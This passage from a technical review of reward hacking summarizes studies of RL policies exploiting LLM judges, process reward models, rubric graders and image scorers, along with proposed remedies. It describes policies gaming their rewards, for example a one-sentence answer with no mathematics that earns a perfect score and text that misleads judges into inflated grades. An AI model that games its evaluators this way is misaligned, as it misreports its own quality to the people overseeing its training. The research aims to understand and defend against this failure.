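which is 0 if nothing has changed and 1 if the judge now passes every wrong answer. These are the results for the smaller policy, which has half a billion parameters and solved 33% of held-out problems before training:

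| Judge | AUC before training | Depth of hacking | Problems solved after 150 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.740 | 0.98 | 9% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 0.759 | 0.99 | 2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.762 | 0.83 | 11% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.829 | 0.85 | 21% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.842 | 0.67 | 30% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.844 | 0.82 | 25% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.885 | 0.37 | 33% |

Across all 12 combinations, the rank correlation between AUC and depth was −0.69, with a 95% interval from −0.94 to −0.14. For the seven judges in the table, which all trained the same policy, it was −0.89. The policy got worse under the weaker judges and stayed at its starting level under the best one, Qwen2.5-7B. Training on the correct answers didn't measurably improve this policy either, so its lack of progress isn't evidence against that judge.

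Even the best judge ended up passing 47% of the wrong answers. These were mostly fluent solutions with a small mistake. In one example from the larger policy (1.5 billion parameters), every step was correct except the last, where the policy added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31.

Accuracy doesn't fully explain the ranking. Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-0.6B had almost the same AUC on the larger policy's solutions but reached depths of 0.80 and 0.98. Within each family of models, the more accurate judge is also the larger one, so either property could be responsible. In a comparison from Gupta and Joshi's review, the best training result was 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter verifier and 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter one, a difference in the same direction as Wang's.

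Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion for longer, open-ended answers in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a policy on medical and scientific questions, each with a *rubric*, a weighted list of criteria that a good answer should meet. The judge decides which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is those criteria's share of the total weight. One judge, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed with the majority of a panel of three stronger models on 92% of criteria in both subjects. The other, GPT-4o-mini, agreed on 83% in medicine and 76% in science.

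Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the criteria that the judge had newly begun to credit. For each one, let $w$ be its weight, $N$ equal 1 if the credit is new, and $U$ equal 1 if all three panel members reject it. The exploitation rate is

$$\frac{\sum w\,N\,U}{\sum w\,N}.$$

Under the weaker judge, this rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. Under the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. The trend is better evidence of exploitation than the level, because even random mistakes would produce some wrong new credits. The weaker judge gave about seven times as many wrong credits in total, but the two judges made the same kinds of mistake in nearly the same proportions. They gave full credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, treated implied points as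 stated, or accepted loosely related points.

On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the policy trained with the weaker judge peaked at step 200 and then lost a quarter of its gain, while the policy trained with the stronger judge kept nearly all of its gain.

However, a better judge could not make up for a poor rubric. When the panel members compared medical answers using the rubric, they preferred the policy trained with the stronger judge to the original model on 86% of prompts, but without the rubric they preferred the original model on 78%. The trained policy's answers were more complete but longer, less relevant and less accurate. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, while 9% penalized errors or unwanted content. Even so, overall quality fell less with the stronger judge than with the weaker one, by less than half as much in medicine and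 about a fifth as much in science.

### Judges that reason before they score

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, found that reasoning does not simply make judges easier to exploit, even though written reasoning might give an attacker more to work with. They used gpt-oss-120b as the gold judge and trained smaller judges, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, to reproduce its scores from 0 to 9. Some gave a score directly, and others reasoned first. Most of the reasoning judges were trained on the gold judge's written reasoning and then with reinforcement learning, while the rest had only reinforcement learning.

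Agreement with the gold judge, on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, did not predict which judges would hold up:

| Judge | Agreement | Gold score late in policy training |
|---|---|---|
| Direct score, 14B | 87.8 | Fell |
| Direct score with rubrics, 14B | 89.7 | Fell |
| Reasoning, practice only, 4B | 85.1 | Fell |
| Reasoning, practice only, 8B | 86.0 | Fell |
| Reasoning, learned from gold judge, 4B | 85.9 | Kept rising |
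| Reasoning, learned from gold judge, 8B | 89.3 | Kept rising |

Policies hacked the direct-score judges at every size, and a KL penalty didn't prevent it, though policies trained with larger judges peaked higher and declined later. Among the 8-billion-parameter judges that learned from the gold judge's reasoning, those that reasoned longer agreed with the gold judge more and produced better policies. So among judges of the same type and size, the more accurate one was again better for training.

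The rising gold scores were misleading. Liu and colleagues read more than 100 outputs from a policy based on Llama-3.1-8B and trained with the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge. The policy had largely stopped doing the tasks and instead wrote text that misled the judge about how to grade it. This also misled the gold judge, even after the researchers changed its instructions to warn against such text. It misled GPT-4.1 too, which is the judge for Arena-Hard, a popular benchmark. The policy scored 89.6% on Arena-Hard's creative writing tasks, ahead of much stronger models such as Gemini 2.5.

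Here "accuracy" means agreement with a gold judge that has an exploit of its own. A judge that imitates the gold judge's reasoning probably learns some of its blind spots, which count as agreement on an ordinary test. A policy that exploits a shared blind spot raises its scores from both judges, so comparing the scores does not reveal the exploit. The gold judge could recognize the exploits that worked on the direct-score judges, so those failures were easier to detect, but that does not mean the reasoning judges were safe.

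The contrast with xVerify may come from the difference in tasks. A verifier with a reference answer only has to decide whether two short answers match, which it can do reliably without an explanation. Judging an open-ended response against general instructions is harder, and a judge that gives only a number may depend more on superficial impressions. Reasoning helps with this harder task, but misleading text in the response can also distort the reasoning.

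### Style and content in a hacked reward

*Process reward models* are judges that score each step of a solution instead of only the final answer. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) tested them with edited solutions, then with gradient-based attacks and finally in training. Rewording a correct solution or changing its length hardly affected the scores, which suggests that the judges lacked the usual biases towards style and length.

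The results were different in training, where Tiwari and colleagues used a 1.5-billion-parameter judge from Skywork to train a small policy on problems from the 2024 AIME. The policy's reward rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, but it never solved more than about 4% of the problems. To find out what the judge was rewarding, they had another model reword the policy's solutions to new problems without changing the mathematics.

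The original policy's solutions had an average reward of 0.246, and the trained policy's had 0.641. Rewording the trained policy's solutions lowered their average to 0.472. Style therefore accounted for 0.169 of the gain, or 43%, and the other 57% came from content that survived the rewording. The policy still solved almost none of the training problems, so that 57% does not reflect better reasoning. The judge was also rewarding solutions whose content looked elaborate but was wrong.

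The second judge, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, failed in a different way. It had resisted the gradient attack, in which an optimizer inserts up to 100 tokens into a flawed solution to raise its score. Yet within 100 training steps, the policy learned to get a perfect reward by writing one introductory sentence with no mathematics in it. This judge checks each step for mistakes, and a solution's reward is its lowest step score, so a response that makes no claims has nothing to penalize. The gradient attack couldn't have found this exploit because it only added tokens to existing solutions.

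In the tests with edited solutions, the Qwen judge was also better than a 7-billion-parameter Skywork judge at noticing altered numbers and invented assumptions. So the judge that seemed better at detecting errors failed more completely, as the third claim predicts. But training used the smaller Skywork judge, and the Qwen and Skywork judges combine their step scores differently. How the Qwen judge computes its reward explains the exploit better than its accuracy does.

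### Training data, policy strength and errors in the gold judge

These experiments rarely change a judge's accuracy without changing something else. Huang and colleagues, for example, fine-tuned their verifier on real attempts by a capable model, which would seldom consist of a bracket or random characters. The verifier could therefore get better at comparing plausible answers without learning to reject nonsense. Training on different examples might have improved accuracy as much without leaving the verifier open to the exploit, although adding attacks to the training data could have drawbacks.

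Exploitation also depends on the policy. A policy that rarely solves a problem gets little reward from honest attempts, so even an unreliable exploit may bring more. The small policy in the AIME experiment was in this position. A stronger policy gains less from an exploit, but its wrong answers are harder to spot. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier without reference answers that correctly rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weaker model but only 17% from a stronger one.

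In training, policy size has had a modest effect so far. Mahmoud and colleagues repeated their medical experiment under the weaker judge with policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters. The exploitation rate rose by about 25 percentage points each time, as it had with the 7-billion-parameter policy. In Wang's experiments, tripling the size of the policy hardly changed the depth of hacking under the best judge and reduced it under Qwen2.5-3B. All of these policies are small by current standards, and they were usually smaller than the judges.

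Finally, the gold judge's errors can make a judge look safer or more accurate than it is. In the mathematics study, GPT-4o agreed closely with people, and a lone bracket is plainly not a correct answer, so the failure there is clear. The rubric study's results are less certain. Mahmoud and colleagues compared their judges with medical and scientific experts, using a score that averages how well a judge identifies passes and failures. The stronger judge scored about 80, within the panel members' range of 79 to 81, and the weaker one scored 76 in medicine and 75 in science. By this measure the two judges are much closer than their agreement with the panel suggests. If the stronger judge makes some of the same errors as the panel, the measured exploitation rate will miss some of its failures. The HealthBench results make it unlikely that shared errors explain the whole difference, because physicians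 wrote that benchmark's criteria and a model outside the panel did the grading.

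## What happens when image generators are optimized against CLIP and aesthetic scorers?

In the experiments with text judges, the policy learned only from the scores. An image scorer is a neural network that takes pixel values as input, so developers of image generators can also calculate how a small change in each pixel would change the score. Attackers use the same calculation to fool image classifiers, so the classifier findings should apply more directly to image scorers than to text judges.

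### How image scorers work

Many image scorers build on CLIP, a model trained on 400 million images and their captions. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, and each turns its input into a vector. Training moves the vectors of an image and its own caption closer together and pushes the vectors of mismatched pairs apart. The CLIP similarity of an image $x$ and a text $t$ is the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

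$$s(t, x) = \frac{\langle f_{\mathrm{text}}(t),\, f_{\mathrm{image}}(x)\rangle}{\|f_{\mathrm{text}}(t)\|\,\|f_{\mathrm{image}}(x)\|}$$

An image can match its caption and still look bad, so developers have built other scorers to predict what people like. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) describes the main ones. Aesthetic Score passes CLIP's image vector through a small network that predicts how attractive the image is, without considering the prompt. HPSv2 and PickScore are versions of CLIP fine-tuned on human preferences. ImageReward also predicts preferences but starts from BLIP, another model of images and text. Because Aesthetic Score, HPSv2 and PickScore all use CLIP, they may share some of its weaknesses, and researchers who use one to check another may miss those weaknesses.

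### Four ways to raise a score

The simplest way to raise an image's score is to change its pixels directly by gradient ascent, taking many small steps in the direction that raises the score fastest. Researchers can also adjust the input of a pretrained generator, which keeps the result among the images the generator can produce. Both methods make one image at a time without training a model.

To improve a generator on all prompts, developers change its weights. Most current generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it over a few dozen steps. Each step is differentiable, so developers can pass the gradient of the score $r$ back through the steps to the weights $\theta$:

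$$\nabla_\theta\, r(x_\theta) = \left(\frac{\partial x_\theta}{\partial \theta}\right)^{\!\top} \nabla_x r(x_\theta)$$

Here $\nabla_x r$ is the direction in which an attacker would change the pixels, and the matrix $\partial x_\theta / \partial \theta$ converts it into changes to the weights. The same formula applies to a generator's input if $\theta$ stands for that input. Changing pixels, inputs or weights this way is therefore close to a classical attack, except that none of these methods has to keep the total change below a fixed limit.

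Reinforcement learning uses only the scores of sampled images, as it does with text judges, so it could find an invisible score-raising pattern only if a sampled image contained part of it by chance. In a 512 by 512 colour image, which has 786,432 values, a small random change typically affects the score about 1/887 as much as an equally large change along the gradient (887 is the square root of the number of values). Differences in colour or layout between sampled images would usually affect the score much more than such a random change. Hong and colleagues cite an earlier hypothesis that gradient methods are more prone to reward hacking because they have access to the scorer's gradient.

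### Higher scores with almost no visible change

In *FuseDream*, Liu, Gong and colleagues (2021) applied a standard one-step attack to a natural image, shifting its pixels slightly in the direction that raised its CLIP similarity to a text. The new image looked almost identical but had a much higher score.

Even when a generator produces the image, optimization can raise the CLIP score without making the image match the prompt. Liu and colleagues used BigGAN, which produces images resembling the photographs in ImageNet. They started from an input that gave a picture of a dog, then adjusted that input to maximize the picture's CLIP similarity to "A photo of a cat". The score rose, but the picture still showed the dog, with slightly different colours.

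Their remedy was to average the score over random variations $x'$ of the image:

$$s_{\mathrm{Aug}}(t, x) = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[s(t, x')\big]$$

CLIP's score can be averaged over variations of an image that has been shifted, resized, recoloured or had a patch cut out. This makes the score much harder to raise with an invisible pattern, because the pattern must work on most variations at once. Optimizing the averaged score quickly turned an image of a dog into a white cat. Liu and colleagues argue that averaging doesn't make CLIP's scores less accurate, because its training images already varied in colour, position and viewpoint.

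Optimizing the average raised the plain CLIP similarity about as much as optimizing the plain similarity directly. A real cat would therefore have scored about as high on plain CLIP as the disguised dog did. The optimizer found the disguised dog because it was closer to the starting point, not because it scored higher. In the earlier Judge A example, by contrast, the exploit outscored the right answers, so a better search would only have found it sooner.

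### Perceptually aligned gradients

Another remedy is to make the scorer itself robust. Tsipras and colleagues noticed that when they changed an image to raise a robust classifier's score for the wrong class, the image began to look like that class. Researchers say such a classifier has *perceptually aligned gradients*, meaning that the changes that raise its score fastest also look meaningful to a person. An ordinary classifier's gradients mostly look like noise.

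The task that Tsipras and colleagues constructed suggests why. If a classifier averages the weak features, gradient ascent can make a typical negative input look like a typical positive one by increasing each of them by a barely noticeable 0.06. After adversarial training, the score rises only if the strong feature changes from −1 to +1.

In *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) used this property to generate images without a generator network. They adversarially trained a ResNet-50, a common image classifier, on ImageNet against changes with a Euclidean length of up to 3. To make an image of a given class, they drew a blurry starting image from a normal distribution fitted to that class, then adjusted its pixels to raise the class score. They allowed a total change of up to 40, measured the same way.

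The resulting images were varied and recognizable, even though the changes could reach a distance of 40, about 13 times the radius of 3 used in training. Training for robustness within that radius doesn't guarantee useful gradients beyond it, so these were a side effect.

The classifier was only 45% accurate. The best ordinary ImageNet classifiers had already reached about 84%, but they used different and larger networks, so robustness accounts for only part of the gap. Still, the classifier was clearly a good judge to optimize against despite its low accuracy. This was because of its adversarial training, and an ordinary classifier with 45% accuracy would not have had the same advantage.

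The evaluation also showed a risk of using one model to check another. The generated images scored 259 on the Inception Score, which rewards images that a standard classifier labels confidently, while BigGAN's scored 233. They did much worse on the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images, scoring 36.0 against BigGAN's 7.4 (lower is better). Santurkar and colleagues suggest that their Inception Score was high because their images are essentially adversarial examples, which often fool other classifiers too.

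A robust classifier can also rely on the wrong features. When Santurkar and colleagues trained one to tell horses from zebras, one version apparently associated horses with blue sky. Editing zebra images to raise its "horse" score then failed to turn the zebras into horses. A blue sky is large and easy to see, so training against small changes does little to stop a classifier from relying on it.

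### A robust version of CLIP

Ganz and Elad (2023), in *CLIPAG*, found that CLIP can acquire perceptually aligned gradients too. They fine-tuned its image encoder on altered images while leaving the text encoder unchanged:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \sum_{(x,t)} \;\max_{\|\delta\|_2 \le 1.5} \mathcal{L}\big(f_{\mathrm{image}}(x+\delta),\, f_{\mathrm{text}}(t)\big)$$

This is adversarial training with a loss $\mathcal{L}$ that is low when an image and its own caption have similar vectors. Under the limit of 1.5, each pixel value can change by only about 1/255 of its range on average.

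Ganz and Elad then used the robust model in CLIPDraw, a program that makes drawings by adjusting curves to increase their CLIP similarity to a text. CLIPDraw normally averages over random variations, much as in *FuseDream*. They made 100 drawings in each setting and used two other CLIP models to match each drawing to one of the 100 texts. Random guessing would be right 1% of the time.

| Scorer that guided the drawing | Averaging | Right text, larger CLIP model | Right text, ConvNeXt CLIP model |
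|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | No | 1% | 2% |
| Robust CLIP | No | 32% | 19% |
| Ordinary CLIP | Yes | 70% | 31% |
| Robust CLIP | Yes | 72% | 52% |

Without averaging, the drawings made with ordinary CLIP scored very low on the other two models, so the exploits hardly transferred. Robust training helped, but averaging helped more. Combining the two worked best, although on one of the two models it scored only slightly better than averaging alone.

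The robust model could also guide pixels directly, without curves or a generator. Over 1,000 steps with averaging, Ganz and Elad turned coarse patches of colour into recognizable scenes. On captions from the photo collection MS-COCO, their images scored 34.7 on CLIP's measure of how well an image matches its text, compared with 33.2 for CogView, a trained generator with 4 billion parameters. The images had a worse FID than CogView's, at 42.3 compared with 27.1.

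Many of the images looked like cartoons, and some contained attempts to spell prompt words such as "town" and "tower". Writing a word is an easy way to match a caption without drawing what it describes. This works on a robust scorer because written words are visible and probably help predict captions. In Ilyas and colleagues' terms, the scorer relies on a predictive feature that small perturbations can't easily remove.

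### What robustness cost in accuracy

Ganz and Elad don't report their model's clean accuracy, but Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues measured how much clean accuracy the same CLIP architecture loses in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025). They used two methods of adversarial fine-tuning on ImageNet, FARE and TeCoA. FARE, which needs no labels, trains the model to keep an altered image's vector close to the original model's vector for the unaltered image. TeCoA trains the model to classify altered images correctly.

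Croce and colleagues tested the models on classification and on judging similarity, where the model must predict which of two images people find more similar to a third. Each table cell shows clean accuracy on the left and robust accuracy on the right. Robust accuracy is measured when the attacker can change each pixel value by up to 4/255.

| Task | Ordinary CLIP | FARE | TeCoA |
|---|---|---|---|
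| Similarity, NIGHTS dataset | 85.1 / 0.0 | 91.1 / 71.8 | 91.0 / 79.1 |
| Similarity, BAPPS dataset | 69.1 / 0.0 | 74.1 / 20.3 | 74.1 / 29.2 |
| Classification, ImageNet | 66.1 / 0.0 | 55.4 / 16.3 | 58.3 / 25.8 |
| Classification, average of 13 other datasets | 70.4 / 0.0 | 53.8 / 21.2 | 46.8 / 23.3 |

The same training made the model better at judging similarity and worse at classification. Croce and colleagues suggest that adversarial training suppresses features that mean little to people and strengthens those related to shape and content. If so, the suppressed features help predict class labels but are mostly noise for predicting people's judgments of similarity.

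A preference scorer's job overlaps with both tasks, because it has to predict human impressions and also check whether the image shows what the prompt asked for. Robust training could therefore help with one part and hurt the other. Croce and colleagues leave using robust models to guide generators to future work.

More suitable training data removed most of the difference in clean accuracy. After further training on NIGHTS, ordinary CLIP had 94.8% clean accuracy and 0.5% robust accuracy, while the FARE model had 95.3% and 80.8%. DreamSim, a combination of three models built for this task, had the highest clean accuracy, 96.2%, but only 0.5% robust accuracy. On this task, the FARE model's clean accuracy was about one point lower than DreamSim's, and its robust accuracy was about 80 points higher. DreamSim was among the most fragile scorers, but several less accurate ones were just as fragile.

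Croce and colleagues also showed how a second scorer can expose an exploit. Starting from a grey image with some noise, they changed the pixels until CLIP's vector matched that of a target photograph. With ordinary CLIP, the result looked like noise, yet CLIP gave it an average similarity of 0.99 to the target. DINO, an image model without a text encoder, gave it 0.07. Images made with a robust CLIP model showed the photograph's subject and colours, and DINO gave them 0.43. The second scorer helped because the exploit didn't work on it, whereas the misleading text that worked on the reasoning judges also worked on the gold judge.

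### Penalizing sharp rewards

The most direct remedy would be to train the generator against a robust preference scorer. Kim and Sim (2026), in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, consider such a scorer impractical because it would need a more expressive model and more labelled data. They cite earlier evidence that robust classifiers steer diffusion models towards better images than ordinary classifiers do, and try to get a similar benefit without retraining the scorer.

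Their idea is that a scorer is least reliable where its score changes steeply. They define the *sharpness* of the score $r$ as the average drop to the worst nearby image:

$$S = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[r(x) - \min_{\|\epsilon\| < \rho} r(x+\epsilon)\Big] \;\approx\; \mathbb{E}_x\left[r(x) - r\!\left(x - \rho\,\frac{\nabla_x r(x)}{\|\nabla_x r(x)\|}\right)\right]$$

The approximation replaces the search for the worst image with one step down the gradient. For a small radius $\rho$, the score drops by roughly $\rho$ times the length of the gradient, so $S$ measures how steep the score is around the generated images.

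Kim and Sim trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 against HPSv2 and tracked the sharpness of the reward. They used PickScore and ImageReward as stand-ins for human preference. Sharpness had a correlation of −0.80 with PickScore and −0.67 with ImageReward. These correlations fit their idea that sharp rewards cause bad images, but don't establish it. The measurements follow one generator trained against one scorer, and any quantity that rises steadily during training will correlate negatively with a quality measure that falls.

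To avoid sharp regions, Kim and Sim train the generator on the score of a slightly worse image:

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\Big[r\big(x_{\theta+\epsilon_\theta} + \delta_x\big)\Big]$$

In each training step, the generator makes an image, and the algorithm calculates a small change $\delta_x$ to the image's pixels and a small change $\epsilon_\theta$ to the generator's weights, both of which lower the score. It then updates the original weights in the direction that would raise the score of the worsened image. The generator gains little from a high score that depends on an exact arrangement of pixels, because the small changes destroy it, but is still rewarded for a high score that survives them.

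They added this step to four existing methods that pass a scorer's gradient into a diffusion model:

- DRaFT passes the gradient through only the last denoising step.
- AlignProp passes it through a random number of final steps.
- ReFL estimates the finished image from a late step and skips the rest.
- DRTune makes a similar jump but calculates gradients at a tenth of the steps, spread over the process.

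The table compares each method before and after the addition, on test prompts from the HPSv2 benchmark. All the methods trained against HPSv2.

| Method | HPSv2.1 | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 23.57 | 20.55 | −0.069 |
| DRaFT | 26.87 → 28.28 | 20.67 → 20.91 | 0.126 → 0.191 |
| AlignProp | 24.93 → 32.02 | 20.21 → 21.53 | 0.032 → 0.528 |
| ReFL | 34.95 → 35.81 | 21.96 → 22.13 | 0.794 → 0.932 |
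| DRTune | 34.93 → 35.57 | 21.91 → 21.92 | 0.842 → 0.903 |

Kim and Sim give conflicting values for a few of these results. For example, DRTune's final ImageReward score is 0.903 in their text and in one table but 1.452 in another.

AlignProp improved most. Without the addition, it had raised the HPSv2.1 score slightly while lowering PickScore below its starting value, a mild sign of reward hacking. With the addition, HPSv2.1 rose by seven points. Because HPSv2.1 was the score used for training, it should have stayed the same or fallen if the addition only blocked exploits. The addition must also have helped the generator find images that the scorer rates highly, perhaps by keeping it from getting stuck near small, sharp peaks, much as the dog that never became a cat was stuck.

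The choice of training method mattered more than the addition. Without the addition, ReFL and DRTune still beat the improved AlignProp on all three scores. The gains also varied with the generator. With ReFL, the addition raised HPSv2.1 by 1.45 points on Stable Diffusion XL, but only 0.21 on Stable Diffusion 3 and 0.16 on Flux.1-dev.

The addition lowered the FID between the trained and original generators' images from 76 to 49 with ReFL but raised it from 89 to 93 with DRTune, so the addition did not work simply by keeping the generator close to its starting point.

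Kim and Sim acknowledge that their evaluation relies mainly on other scorers, which are imperfect proxies for human preference. A human study with 17 annotators supports the results but is too small for firm conclusions. Kim and Sim also didn't train a robust scorer, so their experiment can't measure how much accuracy such a scorer would lose.

Kim and Sim set the radius $\rho$ to 0.01. Taken literally as a Euclidean length over a 512-by-512 image, this allows an average change of about 0.00001 per colour value. If colour values run from 0 to 1, that is hundreds of times smaller than the smallest step in an ordinary image file. Yet the pixel change alone raised AlignProp's HPSv2.1 score by about six points, a surprisingly large effect that needs replication. Such a small radius also can't protect against visible faults. If a scorer overrates garish colours, every image within the radius of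 a garish image is just as garish and gets nearly the same score.

### Visible failures in reinforcement learning

Hong and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Janus-Pro, an open model that generates images, in versions with 1 and 7 billion parameters. Garish colours were among the faults they found. One run used the preference scorer HPS as the reward. Another used Grounding DINO, an object detector, to check whether the image contained what the prompt asked for. A third used a fine-tuned multimodal model to judge how well the image matched the prompt, and a fourth combined HPS with the detector.

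Training against HPS made images vivid and then unrealistically saturated. With the smaller generator, the measured scores began to collapse soon after 1,200 steps. The detector and the prompt judge led to plain scenes centred on single objects. All four rewards also produced structural faults, such as bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body with a bear's head. Unlike the dog's disguise, these failures are visible to anyone.

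To find out why the scorers didn't prevent such faults, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of images, each with one image that had visible artifacts and one that didn't. A scorer got full credit for preferring the clean image and half credit for a tie.

| Scorer | Accuracy on artifact pairs |
|---|---|
| Aesthetic Score | 42% |
| HPS | 53% |
| Grounding DINO | 58% |
| ImageReward | 68% |
| ArtifactReward | 80% |

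Random guessing would usually score between 43% and 57%, so HPS did no better than chance, and Aesthetic Score slightly favoured the faulty images. HPS can predict human preferences well on average and still miss faults like these, which fits the claim that average accuracy hides exploitable failures. No attacker had altered the images to fool the scorers, so robustness to small perturbations wouldn't have prevented these errors.

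Hong and colleagues built the scorer in the last row, ArtifactReward, to fill the gap. It asks a general-purpose vision-language model whether an image contains artifacts and uses the probability of "no" as the score. They optimized the wording of the question automatically with a small set of labelled images. They then added this score to the rewards and had GPT-4o grade the resulting images on WISE, a benchmark for image generation:

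| Reward in training | Realism, 1B | Aesthetics, 1B | Realism, 7B | Aesthetics, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| HPS | 0.45 | 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| HPS and ArtifactReward | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.58 |

Training against HPS made the smaller generator's images more realistic but the larger one's less so. The larger generator was more realistic to begin with, so the scorer's failure to penalize unrealistic images could do it more damage. Adding ArtifactReward improved realism for both but lowered GPT-4o's aesthetic grades. Hong and colleagues attribute the lower grades to less exaggerated colour, so the drop may partly reflect GPT-4o's bias toward saturated images.

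Some other proposed remedies change how training uses the scores. As Kim and Sim describe it, Pref-GRPO replaces an image's raw score with its win rate against other images, which increases the variance of the rewards and stabilizes training. This may help when the scores are too close together, but a scorer that rates oversaturated images higher would still give them higher win rates.

Gradient methods can cause visible failures too. Hong and colleagues report that DRaFT's developers saw generators lose diversity and repeat visual patterns specific to the scorer. A diffusion model uses the same weights for every prompt, so training favours changes that raise the score on many images. A general shift in colour or style does this more easily than a pattern fitted to one picture. The nearly invisible exploits came from optimizing single images, where the changes didn't have to work for other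 prompts.

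## Does a policy in training attack a judge the way a bounded perturbation does?

The attacker in the classifier theorems receives one input and may change it only slightly. A policy that learns to oversaturate every picture starts from no particular image, and its output doesn't have to stay close to one. These differences affect how far the classifier results apply to judges.

### The objection to small perturbations

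Some security researchers doubted early on that small perturbations described what real attackers do. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, found that well over fifty papers on defending classifiers assumed a bounded perturbation of a random example. They looked for a real system whose attackers would have to stay within such a bound and found no compelling example. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over, and spammers compose their images from scratch. The norms used to bound perturbations are also a poor measure of what people notice. Moving a picture sideways by one pixel is barely visible, but for most images it is a large change under these norms.

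Gilmer and colleagues instead sort attackers by what they may submit. Some must produce an input that nobody can distinguish from the original, some only have to preserve the original's content or deliver a payload such as an advertisement, and some may submit anything. A policy is close to the last kind, since it can write any text and the judge will score it.

Testing is harder without a limit on the size of the perturbation. Researchers can assume that an image keeps its label after a tiny change, but not after an arbitrary one. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed a contest in which attackers could submit any picture of a bird or a bicycle, so people would have to look at every submission and agree unanimously on what it showed. Experiments on reward hacking likewise need a gold judge, because the policy writes new text that has no label yet.

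### How the two attackers differ

| | Bounded attacker | Policy in training |
|---|---|---|
| Limit | Distance from one given input | Divergence from the reference policy, and the number of samples and training steps |
| Information | Often the classifier's gradients | Usually only the scores of its own responses |
| True label | Stays the same | Depends on the response, and can improve |
| Scope | Usually a separate change for each input | The same weights for every prompt |
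| Discovery | Calculates a harmful change | Must sample a response before training can reinforce it |
| Defender's reply | The classifier usually stays fixed | Developers can retrain the judge along the way |

A limit on KL divergence does not restrict how different a response may look. If a policy moves all its probability to a rare set of responses, the divergence depends only on how rare they were, whether they differ from ordinary answers by a comma or share no words with them. The KL limit also applies to an average, while a norm limit applies to every input separately. Under a KL limit of 1 nat, a policy can devote a tenth of its output to an exploit that originally appeared about once in 570,000 responses.

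A text policy sees only the judge's scores, while most bounded attackers also use its gradients, as do developers who optimize images against a scorer. Scores are still enough for trial and error. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* notes that a model can't use trial and error against a judge that checks it only once, after training. Even then, developers create some optimization pressure against that judge if they use its verdict to stop a run or change its settings.

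The difference in labels matters most, because a bounded attacker succeeds only by causing a mistake, while a policy can also raise its score by writing better answers. Gilmer and colleagues warn that adversarial examples may be the wrong model of the problem if attackers have an easier way to reach their goal than causing an error. A judge's errors may also give the policy nothing to exploit. Wahi points out that a judge that overrates every response by the same amount still ranks them correctly, so best-of-n selection against it does no harm. A search for the judge's worst mistake near each input can therefore exaggerate the danger from a policy that finds it easier to improve its answers than to exploit the judge. It can also understate the danger, because the policy doesn't have to stay near any input.

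A policy's exploits also tend to work across prompts, since it answers every prompt with the same weights. The same thing happens when developers optimize a shared instruction instead of the weights. In one production system that Wahi describes, a revised instruction used the judge's preferred vocabulary. The pass rate on one criterion rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system became no more precise at identifying defects.

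Finally, the difficulty of defense depends on who commits first. If the attacker has to commit to a method first, the defender can collect examples of its output and train on them. A frozen judge is harder to defend because it commits first and must withstand every method anyone might try. Retraining the judge between rounds makes the contest more like spam filtering, where both sides keep adapting.

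### Training an attacker against reward models

Bukharin and colleagues built an attacker that resembles a policy more than a bounded perturbation. Their method, Adv-RM, uses reinforcement learning to train a language model to write bad responses that a target reward model $R_1$ scores highly. The true quality is unknown during the search, so a second reward model $R_2$ serves as a rough check. The attacker's reward is

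$$R_{\mathrm{adv}}(x,y) = \begin{cases} R_1(x,y) - \lambda R_2(x,y) & \text{if } R_1(x,y) > T(x) \\ R_1(x,y) - C & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The threshold $T(x)$ is the average score that $R_1$ gives to the starting policy's responses to the same prompt. The constant $C$ ensures that a response below the threshold always earns less than one above it. Bukharin and colleagues tried $\lambda$ values of 8, 10 and 12, so once a response passes the threshold, the attacker gains most by lowering $R_2$'s score.

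One weakness of relying on disagreement between two models is that they can also disagree about good responses. The correlation between disagreement and the gold score was −0.70 on the attacker's responses but only −0.05 on ordinary ones. Large disagreements are therefore a good sign of very bad responses, but small ones are little help in judging quality.

A synthetic test used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold judge and 8-billion-parameter models trained on its labels as the targets. An attack succeeded if the target and the gold judge ranked a pair of responses in opposite orders. Under a stricter criterion, the attacking response had to score above average with the target and more than 1.96 standard deviations below average with the gold judge.

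| Attack | Success | Success, strict criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing words with synonyms (TextFooler) | 18.8% | 0% |
| Rewriting in another style (StyleAdv) | 0% | 0% |
| Ordinary policy, trained three times too long | 7.6% | 1.3% |
| Adv-RM | 100% | 100% |

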